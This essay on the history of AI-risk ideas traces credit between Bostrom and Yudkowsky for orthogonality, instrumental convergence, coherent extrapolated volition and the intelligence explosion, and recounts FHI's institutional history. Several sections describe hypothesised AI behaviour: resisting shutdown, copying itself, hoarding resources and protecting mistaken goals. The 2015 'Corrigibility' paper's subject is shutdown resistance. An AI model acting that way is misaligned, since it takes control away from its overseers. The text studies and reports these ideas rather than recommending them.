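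Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and William MacAskill gave the argument its most systematic form in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a 2019 working paper revised in 2021. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that are nearly best overall are also nearly best for the far future. In the 2021 version, they assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and suppose that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would eliminate 1% of that risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, every $100 spent does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, $100 still does as much good as saving about 100 lives, while the best global health charities need a few thousand dollars to save one.

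Population size matters in Greaves and MacAskill's version because they compare safety with helping people now, whereas Bostrom compared it with reaching the same future sooner. Their case is therefore more open to doubts about how many people there will be and whether anyone can estimate such small changes in probability.

Toby Ord relied less on arithmetic in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and his notes credit Bostrom with the concept. He accepted the argument from the size of the future but added others, such as what people owe to the generations that built civilisation, so that a reader who rejects utilitarianism still has reasons to agree. He put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which made AI the largest single risk in his estimate.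 Bostrom had not ranked superintelligence first in 2002.

### Arbitrary goals and paperclips

Bostrom first published the idea behind the orthogonality thesis in 2003, in a short conference paper titled *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that it seemed perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as it could, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team might build such a machine by mistake, he wrote, and it would start turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

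The paperclip example became famous, and people still dispute who thought of it. Yudkowsky described a hostile AI devoted to making endless paperclips in a message to the Extropians list in March 2003. The conference volume containing Bostrom's version gives only a year, and Bostrom describes the version on his website as slightly revised, so these documents are too imprecise to establish who was first by a few months. The choice of object doesn't affect the theory, and Bostrom had already made the same point with park benches in 1998.

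Bostrom had not always leaned so clearly that way. In the 1997 essay he warned against assuming that superintelligences would be spiritual or intellectual by nature, but he also took seriously what he called the strong convergence hypothesis, that all sufficiently advanced civilisations would end up alike. This could happen, for example, if every superintelligence found the same sound reason not to colonise space and acted on it. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's position in 1998 that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it, though Yudkowsky was prepared to risk humanity's future on this, while Bostrom raised his version only as a possibility to keep in mind.

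Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis nine years after he published the paperclip example. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary, and argued that, with minor exceptions, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. By intelligence he meant only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The exceptions include a mind too simple to store a complicated goal, and one that urgently wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long.

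The thesis relies heavily on this narrow definition of intelligence. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and remain indifferent. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Bostrom leaves open whether such a machine would be irrational in some richer sense, since it could be dangerous either way.

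Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the view Yudkowsky had defended in 1998, but Bostrom does not present it as a reply to him, and Yudkowsky had long since given that view up. In 1999, Yudkowsky told Bostrom that superintelligences would probably have no separate goal system. By June 2001 he was writing *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length document about how to design such a system. In it he treated a machine whose only goal is to prove a theorem as something fools could build, so he already allowed for very strange final goals eleven years before the thesis had a name.

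Later writers generally credit the orthogonality thesis to Bostrom, who cites Yudkowsky for related points in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". He quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers, where bug-eyed aliens carry off women in torn dresses because the artist forgot to ask what an alien would find attractive. He also refers readers to Yudkowsky on the problem of giving a machine the values one wants it to have. The thesis does not cover which combinations of intelligence and goal engineers are likely to build, and Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence any particular goal that respects human beings may be hard in practice.

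### Means that suit almost any end

Yudkowsky published first on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. In a section of *Creating Friendly AI* headed "Convergent Subgoals", he explained why some aims appear without anyone designing them. An agent with a lasting goal wants the future to contain something capable that shares the goal. It can easily ensure this by staying in existence and becoming more capable. The agent need not care about itself, because a newcomer from another star with the same goals would serve just as well.

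He listed some of these aims as useful to a designer, including self-enhancement and curiosity, and others as aims to avoid, including turning human bodies into material for computing. Unless one of its goals gave it a reason to leave things as they were, a machine would use up the last of the solar system's matter even if it gained very little by doing so. He also gave exceptions. For example, a machine whose goal is to get something done once, irreversibly, has no reason to survive afterwards.

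Nevertheless, he decided that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a machine that values people will not defeat its own purpose by destroying them as a means to something else. The danger comes when its values have already failed, and he gave this as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence was friendly.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the idea better known with "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. He began with a robot whose only goal is to play chess and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

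In 2012 Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its present name and listed five aims it covers: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. Four of these have clear counterparts in Yudkowsky's 2001 text, which does not list better technology separately. Bostrom went further in explaining why modest goals give no protection. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count and guard against error, if it has no better use for them. He also noted that an agent facing equally powerful rivals, or one without easy access to space, may lose more than it gains by expanding further.

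In the note where he gives credit, Bostrom calls two of Omohundro's papers pioneering and says that the underlying idea is the same as his own. He also cites David Chalmers but does not mention Yudkowsky, who had published the idea seven years before Omohundro. Bostrom's word "convergent", which Omohundro did not make his label, may not have come from Yudkowsky's text, because Bostrom had been writing about convergence hypotheses since 1997. His remark about civilisations and space was also an early version of the point about resources. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a computer program works to preserve itself and gather resources.

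Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine should preserve its present goals. In 2003 Bostrom found it reassuring that an agent protects its goals. He wrote that a friend who wants to become somebody who would hurt you is not your friend, so a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being so. Yudkowsky had already listed the preservation of present goals among the things to avoid, because programmers make mistakes and a machine that protects its goals will preserve those mistakes too. Bostrom's argument holds if the programmers get the goals right. Yudkowsky was planning for errors, so he wanted the machine to treat what the programmers had written as an imperfect description of what they meant.

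### Coherent extrapolated volition

Programmers who cannot write down the right goal for a machine might instead tell it how to find that goal. Yudkowsky (2004) offered a method for this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he described as an update to his theory of Friendly AI. He began with a person who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The person picks box A but, in the sense that matters, wants box B, because the diamond is there.

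Yudkowsky extended this idea to correct for flawed thinking and character as well as missing facts. The machine would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act where these improved wishes agreed strongly enough. "Volition" is his word for the wish, "extrapolated" for the improvement and "coherent" for the agreement. The plan assumes that people's improved wishes would agree enough for the machine to act, which nobody has shown.

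Bostrom had suggested something similar to Yudkowsky's proposal a year earlier. He wrote that if we are unsure how to judge an outcome, we could ask a superintelligence to estimate how we would have judged it after thinking for a very long time with better memory and intelligence. He also proposed using it to help establish what we really meant by a request. Yudkowsky described the same improvements to human judgement, but he made acting on the answer the machine's purpose, whereas Bostrom described a question people might ask it. Yudkowsky also tried to say how the machine should combine the wishes of billions of people.

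The ideas behind coherent extrapolated volition predate 2003. In 1982, I. J. Good suggested that people might build a superintelligent machine first and ask it about ethics afterwards. In February 1999, Bostrom told the Extropians that a machine should want to interpret its values as its creators intended. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. The name and the full proposal are Yudkowsky's, and Bostrom credits him with both in *Superintelligence*, where he discusses the proposal at length.

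### The intelligence explosion, from debate to formula

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both credit the idea of an intelligence explosion to earlier writers. Their circles debated how fast it would happen. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and cited Vinge and the 1998 discussion that Hanson had organised. Yudkowsky thought much the same. Hanson disagreed, and in November 2008 he and Yudkowsky began to argue about it on Overcoming Bias. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

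Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using each to improve the others, keep the results to itself, and then suddenly take over most industries. He asked what would make an investor believe this. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding and broke up without coming close to taking over anything. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are not enough. Tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

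Yudkowsky answered that AI has a property he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains, but an AI that improves its own thinking also improves its ability to make further improvements. He believed that recursivity, together with the way early wins help bring later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson added most of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his own list of factors, but wrote that he was not sure he understood recursivity and could not see that AIs had more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

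In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the dispute into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system by its builders, the rest of the world and eventually the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose engineers supply 10 units of effort a year and the machine adds one unit for each point of its capability. At 10 points of capability, the total is 20 units. If recalcitrance is 10, capability rises by 2 points a year. Later growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as the machine improves.

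| Capability | Total effort per year | Points gained per year if recalcitrance stays at 10 | If it doubles whenever effort doubles | If it halves whenever effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 70 | 80 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the machine) stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to the effort applied, the machine improves at a steady pace, however much it contributes to its own design. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential, and the example resembles the series of shrinking doubling times that Yudkowsky posted in 1998.

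Much of the 2008 debate fits into these terms. Hanson was in effect arguing that recalcitrance stays high, because progress needs so many small insights, and that most optimisation power comes from the wider economy, so no single project gets far ahead. Yudkowsky expected the machine's own contribution to far exceed everyone else's. Bostrom was closer to Yudkowsky and thought a takeoff lasting decades less likely than a faster one. This conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, which can't settle the disagreement because nobody can measure recalcitrance except by dividing the effort by the progress it brought. Yudkowsky had discussed similar questions in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", his 2013 technical report, which the debate volume reprints.

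### The ideas side by side

| Idea | Earliest dated text by either man | Forerunners and parallels | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bostrom, draft 2001, journal 2002 | Leslie's 1996 book on extinction | Ord credits Bostrom |
| Safety matters more than speed | Bostrom, 2003 | Ćirković's estimate of lost lives, 2002 | Effective altruists cite Bostrom, often for the cost of extinction |
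| Machine that uses up the solar system to solve a problem | Both, 2001 | An example attributed to Minsky | Bostrom cites Yudkowsky |
| Orthogonality thesis | Bostrom, park benches 1998; Bostrom, 2003; named by Bostrom, 2012 | Hume on belief and desire | Later writers credit Bostrom |
| Paperclip maximiser | Both, 2003 | Bostrom's park benches | Disputed |
| Instrumental convergence | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Ryan's 1977 novel; Bostrom on civilisations, 1997; Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom credits Omohundro |
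| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Good, 1982; Bostrom, 2003 | Bostrom credits Yudkowsky |
| Intelligence explosion | Neither | Good, 1965; Vinge, 1993 | Both name earlier writers |
| Optimisation power and recalcitrance | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky's 2013 report | Bostrom's own formula |

The table gives some support to Goertzel's view that Yudkowsky anticipated the ideas in *Superintelligence*, but only for part of the book. Goertzel knew the early material well, and *Creating Friendly AI* opens with his endorsement, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky published before Bostrom on convergent subgoals and on having a machine work out what people would want, but Bostrom was earlier on arbitrary goals and on why the long-run future matters so much. Bostrom's case for the long-run future did more than any design for a friendly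 machine to bring effective altruists to the subject.

### What *Superintelligence* credits, and what footnotes miss

Bostrom names Yudkowsky several times in the book, including in the discussion of coherent extrapolated volition. In the fourth chapter, he quotes Yudkowsky on why AI progress might look sudden. Yudkowsky argued that people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although the two are almost at the same point on a scale of all possible minds. A machine could therefore spend years below the village idiot's level and pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

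In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks several dozen people, in alphabetical order, for extensive discussions, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, Ord and MacAskill. He doesn't say what any of them contributed. He writes that he tried to be diligent about citations but that the influences were too many to document in full.

A citation can also make an idea seem borrowed when it wasn't. When Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft in 2002, he may have learned the example from it, or he may have already known the example and cited the fullest treatment he could find.

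In his 2008 paper on instrumental convergence, Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for discussing the ideas with him. Four years later Bostrom credited Omohundro. The idea may have passed from Yudkowsky to Omohundro in conversation, and then to Bostrom through Omohundro's paper. In that case Bostrom's credit was honest but left out Yudkowsky, who had published the idea first. Omohundro may equally have had the idea before he spoke to Yudkowsky, since he argued from the economic theory of rational agents, which was publicly available.

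## The joint publications

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's main joint work is a 2014 book chapter on the ethics of AI. Bostrom also edited a book that included two chapters by Yudkowsky, and he turned one of Yudkowsky's blog puzzles into a journal article. Yudkowsky later wrote a paper with a researcher from FHI.

### Yudkowsky on biases, in Bostrom's book

Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Oxford University Press in 2008. Yudkowsky had drafted his two chapters for it two years earlier, when FHI was in its first year. His *Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several transhumanist and AI mailing lists on 4 June, linked to both drafts and invited corrections. He called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 text, which his own institute had published. He also posted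 part of the other chapter to SL4, one of the lists, and drew criticism that survives in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

The other chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, has little to do with AI. Yudkowsky (2006) reasons that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so anyone who does it will probably do it by mistake, and he reviews what psychologists know about mistakes. He imagines asking the leading expert on "Substance P", an explosive that could wreck the planet, how strong a radio signal would set it off. The expert guesses 4,000 terawatts and is 99% confident that it would take more than 500 terawatts. People who start from a best guess tend to adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring, so their ranges are too narrow. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to 1,000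 general-knowledge questions. About 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

Another error is that people often find a prediction more believable as details are added, even though each detail makes it less probable. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher figure for the same suspension combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Yudkowsky applies this to human extinction because many different disasters could cause it.

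He also describes a survey that asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" depends on how many people could live in the future, but if feelings respond so weakly to numbers, few readers will be moved ten times as much by a future ten times as large.

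These findings can also give reason to doubt Yudkowsky's own fears. A story in which one team builds an AI that rapidly improves itself and then kills everyone combines several claims, and its vividness may make it seem more likely than it is. He knew that people could use the research selectively, and warned that every true but uncomfortable idea will resemble some known error. He offered himself as an example of overconfidence. In the printed version, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls claiming a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and calls this "complete gibberish".

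Almost all the psychology comes from other researchers, chiefly Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Yudkowsky takes from Bostrom the "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate futures that would make good films, but does not thank him in the acknowledgement. The printed text omits the draft's account of how Yudkowsky found the psychological research by accident online. It also refers to "global catastrophic and existential risks" where the draft mentions only existential risks, a change that better fits the book's title. Either the editors or Yudkowsky could have wanted these changes.

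### Yudkowsky on AI, in the same book

Bostrom had more to do with the AI chapter. Yudkowsky (2006) thanks him for comments, along with Ćirković, Hanson, Goertzel and others. He also writes that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works to cite on the catastrophic risks of AI. Bostrom had published his paper with the paperclip example three years before. The paper is short, and Yudkowsky may not have counted it as major, but the remark suggests that he didn't think he was building on Bostrom's work on AI. He does cite Bostrom for the definition of existential catastrophe.

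The chapter starts with why people misjudge AI. If an organ needed ten genes to work and half the population carried each of them, only one person in 1,024 would have the complete organ, so it would be of little use to the species. Evolution can therefore build complicated organs only from genes that nearly everyone shares, and Yudkowsky concludes that human minds are alike in their basic machinery. This lets people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. Two AI designs, however, might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so the method fails for machines.

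He calls one resulting mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, since the machine would also have to have the goal of making them. Claims that AI will wipe out humanity because it could, or cure diseases because it could, make the same mistake.

Critics often told Yudkowsky that a friendly AI was impossible because a machine able to rewrite its own code could remove any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to, and gave the example that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. A machine might still change itself by accident, so he suggested that it could prove each change safe before making it, much as engineers prove that a chip with 155 million transistors works as designed. He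 thought this idea was worth studying but did not claim to know how to do it.

Builders could also give the machine the wrong motives from the start. In what Yudkowsky calls philosophical failure, they build what they intended but it does not help anyone, such as an AI programmed to impose their favourite political system. In technical failure, the code does not do what they think it does. His example, which he admits may be apocryphal, is a neural network that the US Army wanted to use for spotting camouflaged tanks. It passed its tests, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. He applies the story to a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard to have machines learn to value human happiness from smiles and other expressions. Such a machine might behave well while weak and then, once powerful,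 fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the tank analogy does not apply in general to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards.

To explain why progress could suddenly speed up, Yudkowsky compares AI with the first nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. A single improvement then produces a total of

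1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

At *k* = 0.9994 the series adds up to about 1,670 and the process dies out, while at *k* = 1.0006 it grows without limit. A slight change in the machine could therefore greatly change what happens next. The comparison shows that such a jump is possible, but not that it is likely. Enrico Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of his reactor would take *k* to 1, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

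Yudkowsky nevertheless thought sharp jumps probable. If one happens, the first machine to cross the threshold may determine everyone's future, so he wanted the first AI to be Friendly. He also hoped it would come before advanced nanotechnology, for much the same reason Bostrom had given in 2002.

### "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"

Bostrom's copy of the chapter he wrote with Yudkowsky (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011) is a draft for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which they then expected to be published in 2011. MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) announced the book's release on 19 June 2014, a few weeks before *Superintelligence* came out.

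*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, begins with a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm rejects black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones, even though the bank has hidden applicants' race from it. An auditor may never find out why if the algorithm is a complicated neural network. With a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of readable tests, the auditor might discover that it uses addresses and penalises people who have lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want even algorithms no more intelligent than a person to be open to inspection, predictable to the people they affect, hard to manipulate, and run by somebody who can be held responsible for failures.

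Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to AI that can work in many fields. A toaster's designer can list what might go wrong inside it, but the makers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not list its moves in advance. If it had played only moves they had chosen, it would have played no better than they did. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Engineers likewise could not foresee everything a general AI would do, so they would have to check what it is trying to achieve. The argument closely follows Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and the paper cites a talk he gave in 2006 for part of it.

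The chapter next asks when a machine would matter morally for its own sake. The authors discuss two qualities that philosophers commonly link to moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. On this view, hurting a sentient machine would need as strong a justification as hurting a mouse, and a machine that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have full human status. They add two principles about beings that have the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

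- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if they differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

They compare rejecting the substrate principle to racism, because it would mean treating silicon or carbon as a racist treats skin colour. To support the ontogeny principle, they point out that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same status as any other. A machine's creators might still have special duties to it, as parents have to their own child. The principles do not imply that a computer could be conscious. This would make them hard to apply, because someone would first have to establish that the machine and the person have the same experience.

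Machines might also have properties that are new to human ethics. One might reason like a person but have no experiences, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open what we would owe it. Another might run very fast. Suppose an uploaded mind, a copy of a human brain running on a computer at 1,000 times normal speed, were sentenced to four years in prison. Four years by the court's clock would feel like 4,000 years to the prisoner, while four years of the prisoner's own time would pass in about a day and a half. They propose that subjective time should count when the length of an experience matters, but say they are not arguing for this principle.

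Uploads could copy themselves too. If one wanted as many copies as possible and the number doubled every hour, there would be more than eight billion within a day and a half. People now believe both that everyone may decide how many children to have and that society should provide for children whose parents cannot, but a society of fast-copying minds could not keep both rules for long.

Superintelligence comes last and takes up about four of the 17 pages. Moral status and unusual minds together take about eight, general AI about three and present-day algorithms about two. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Bostrom's definition of existential risk and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil held that nobody can control an intelligent being. They answer him with a version of the murder pill, this time offered to Gandhi, who would refuse it because he does not now want to kill. They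 infer that most machines able to modify themselves will probably keep the goals they started with.

They do not find this entirely reassuring. If Archimedes had built a lasting mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, it might have gone on defending slavery. Random changes to its values would not have helped, because most random changes in ethics are for the worse. They ask how Archimedes could have built a machine that would recognise later moral progress without anyone telling him what he had got wrong. Here they combine Bostrom's reassuring idea from 2003, that a friendly machine would protect its goals, with Yudkowsky's worry since 2001 that it would protect its makers' mistakes.

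The question about Archimedes is close to the one behind coherent extrapolated volition, but the chapter never mentions that proposal. In *LINK*, a LessWrong thread about the draft, one reader searched for the word "friendly" and found no matches. Another guessed that Yudkowsky had written the parts on algorithms, general AI and superintelligence, and that Bostrom had written the two on moral status and unusual minds. The citations fit that guess fairly well, since the parts on general AI and superintelligence cite Yudkowsky's work and the part on unusual minds cites Bostrom's paper on future evolution. But they don't prove it, because coauthors often cite each other and Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for more than a decade.

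### Pascal's Mugging

Two years before the date on that draft, Bostrom published an article under his own name based on one of Yudkowsky's puzzles. In October 2007, on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky had imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high, and four give a far larger number.

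If *p* is the probability that the threat is real and *N* is the number of victims, the expected number of deaths from refusing is *p* × *N*. Even if *p* is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this number is unimaginably large, so somebody who simply maximises expected value should pay. Choosing a smaller *p* may not help, because a common rule gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities and the mugger's number takes only a few symbols to write down. Hanson suggested that the probability of being in a position to decide the fate of *N* others should shrink as *N* grows, because very few people can ever be in that position. If *p* falls in proportion to 1/*N*, *p* × *N* stays the same however many victims the mugger names.

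Bostrom's version, "Pascal's Mugging", appeared in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2009. It is a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back handsomely. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the man will keep his word. A promise of 2,000 times the wallet's contents is then worth twice the contents on average, so handing it over looks profitable. Pascal objects that a larger promise is harder to believe, but the mugger only has to find one that grows faster than Pascal's doubts. He ends up offering 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. At odds of one in a quadrillion, the expected gain is

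10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 days,

and Pascal gives him the wallet.

The puzzle suggests that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by unlimited values; neither man was recommending that anyone pay. Critics have since used it against arguments that rest on the enormous size of the future. Yudkowsky denies that his case about AI is of this kind, because he thinks disaster is likely. Of all the joint work, the puzzle fits Goertzel's account best, since Yudkowsky supplied the idea informally and Bostrom took it to an academic journal. But Bostrom made it less technical, not more, by removing the notation and leaving a story that a reader can follow without mathematics.

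### "Corrigibility"

By 2015 staff at the two institutes were also working together. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote "Corrigibility" with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. By Sandberg's account, FHI had hired Armstrong in 2011 to work on technical AI safety. The four asked how to design an AI that would let its makers correct it or switch it off, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. They examined several ways to give an agent preferences that would make it shut down when a button was pressed, but none met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

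### Did the coauthored chapter bring Yudkowsky into academia?

The journalist Tom Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that Yudkowsky had existed outside academia until he wrote the ethics chapter with Bostrom, and that their coauthorship "symbolised the entrance of his unorthodox ideas". Ough cites only this chapter, which he dates to 2011. He mentions *Global Catastrophic Risks* just before this but does not say that Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters.

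Those chapters came out three years before the date Ough gives and six years before the Cambridge handbook. The chapter on biases has 29 pages and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) has 38, and Yudkowsky is the sole author of both. He had also published a chapter on the structure of intelligence in an academic collection that Goertzel co-edited in 2007. By the end of 2009, Russell and Norvig had discussed his 2008 AI chapter in the third edition of their textbook, so AI students could read about Friendly AI there before the earliest dated draft of the ethics chapter. Some LessWrong readers doubted that Russell and Norvig had summarised him correctly.

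The ethics chapter is also an odd choice for presenting Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas. It doesn't use the term "Friendly AI", and most of it deals with biased algorithms, moral status and other questions that a philosopher could discuss without accepting any of his beliefs about superintelligence. The 2008 chapter on AI argues at much greater length for his distinctive views, including a sudden jump in intelligence and the need to get the first such machine right.

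Ough does say "symbolised", which is weaker than saying the chapter caused anything. Sharing a byline with an Oxford professor in a Cambridge handbook may have impressed people who had not read *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Ough is also right that Bostrom helped Yudkowsky reach academic readers, but Bostrom was already doing so as an editor by 2006. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks.

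## Institutional records: staff, offices, events and money

Yudkowsky's 2008 talk in Oxford was one of many documented dealings between FHI and the two movements. Staff lists, conference programmes and grant pages show who worked where, who met whom and who paid. They are especially useful for working out what happened first, such as whether FHI had its subject and its income before effective altruists had much money to give.

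FHI's founding money came from neither movement. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, reports that Bostrom learned through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small portion went to FHI. According to institute legend, Bostrom sat beside Martin at a dinner and talked about existential risk and transhumanism, but Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which. Ough describes no role for Yudkowsky in the founding.

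Some of FHI's staff came from the Extropians list. Sandberg arrived in January 2006, and for a time he and Bostrom both lodged with Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher who also greatly influenced longtermism. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology and another Extropian, joined in 2011. But Bostrom could not simply appoint old acquaintances. Philosophy faculty staff interviewed Sandberg for his post, and he recalls that some later recruits had to produce work that outsiders on the appointment panels could understand.

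### Blogs, conferences and workshops with the rationalists

Overcoming Bias published its first post on 20 November 2006, a year after FHI opened. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki page, lists 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest archived copies, beginning with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson. The others include Sandberg and Hal Finney, another veteran of the Extropians list, as well as Rebecca Roache and Nicholas Shackel, who were both FHI research fellows by the end of that year. The blog therefore reunited part of the Extropians list, alongside academic economists and philosophers.

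Accounts differ on who founded the blog. According to Rice's timeline, Hanson started it and FHI seems to have given some early support, while Ough writes that FHI staff co-founded it. Both can be right if a research associate such as Hanson counts as staff.

Sandberg calls the blog a seed for LessWrong. According to Rice's timeline, FHI sponsored the new forum in 2009 but contributed very little to it directly. LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes FHI as an affiliate of both sites. "Affiliate" is a vague term, but here it seems to have meant mainly goodwill and Oxford's reputation, since the forum grew out of Yudkowsky's posts.

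Bostrom used the older blog to try out unfinished work. On 1 January 2009 he posted a proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. He suggested they imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how probable they think it is, and let the delegates bargain. He mentioned a paper in progress with Ord, which apparently was still unpublished nine years later. Bostrom therefore presented the idea to readers of a rationalist blog before any journal published it. This does not fit Goertzel's account, in which Yudkowsky thinks aloud online and Bostrom later writes up the ideas for academics.

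Sandberg lists AI as one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which he considers a milestone in building an academic community around them. Yudkowsky spoke there about one danger among many, when FHI still did much of its work on human enhancement. His appearance shows that Bostrom's institute thought him worth hearing two years before it made AI a priority, but not that he persuaded it to do so.

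FHI changed direction with the Winter Intelligence Conference of 14 to 17 January 2011, its first event explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind had just started, was one of the speakers. FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* among attendees. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI had grown into a separate book.

People cite two appointments as signs of FHI's turn to AI. Stuart Armstrong joined in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to do technical research on AI safety. Neither could have given Bostrom his subject, because he already had the draft manuscript. They could still have influenced the finished text, since an FHI study group discussed the chapters as he wrote them, and some of those discussions led to separate papers.

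FHI held a second Winter Intelligence Conference in December 2012, alongside AGI-12, a meeting of researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (machines able to work in many fields). PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists a keynote by Bostrom, "The Superintelligence Control Problem". He had hoped to write a paper on this subject over Christmas in 1998.

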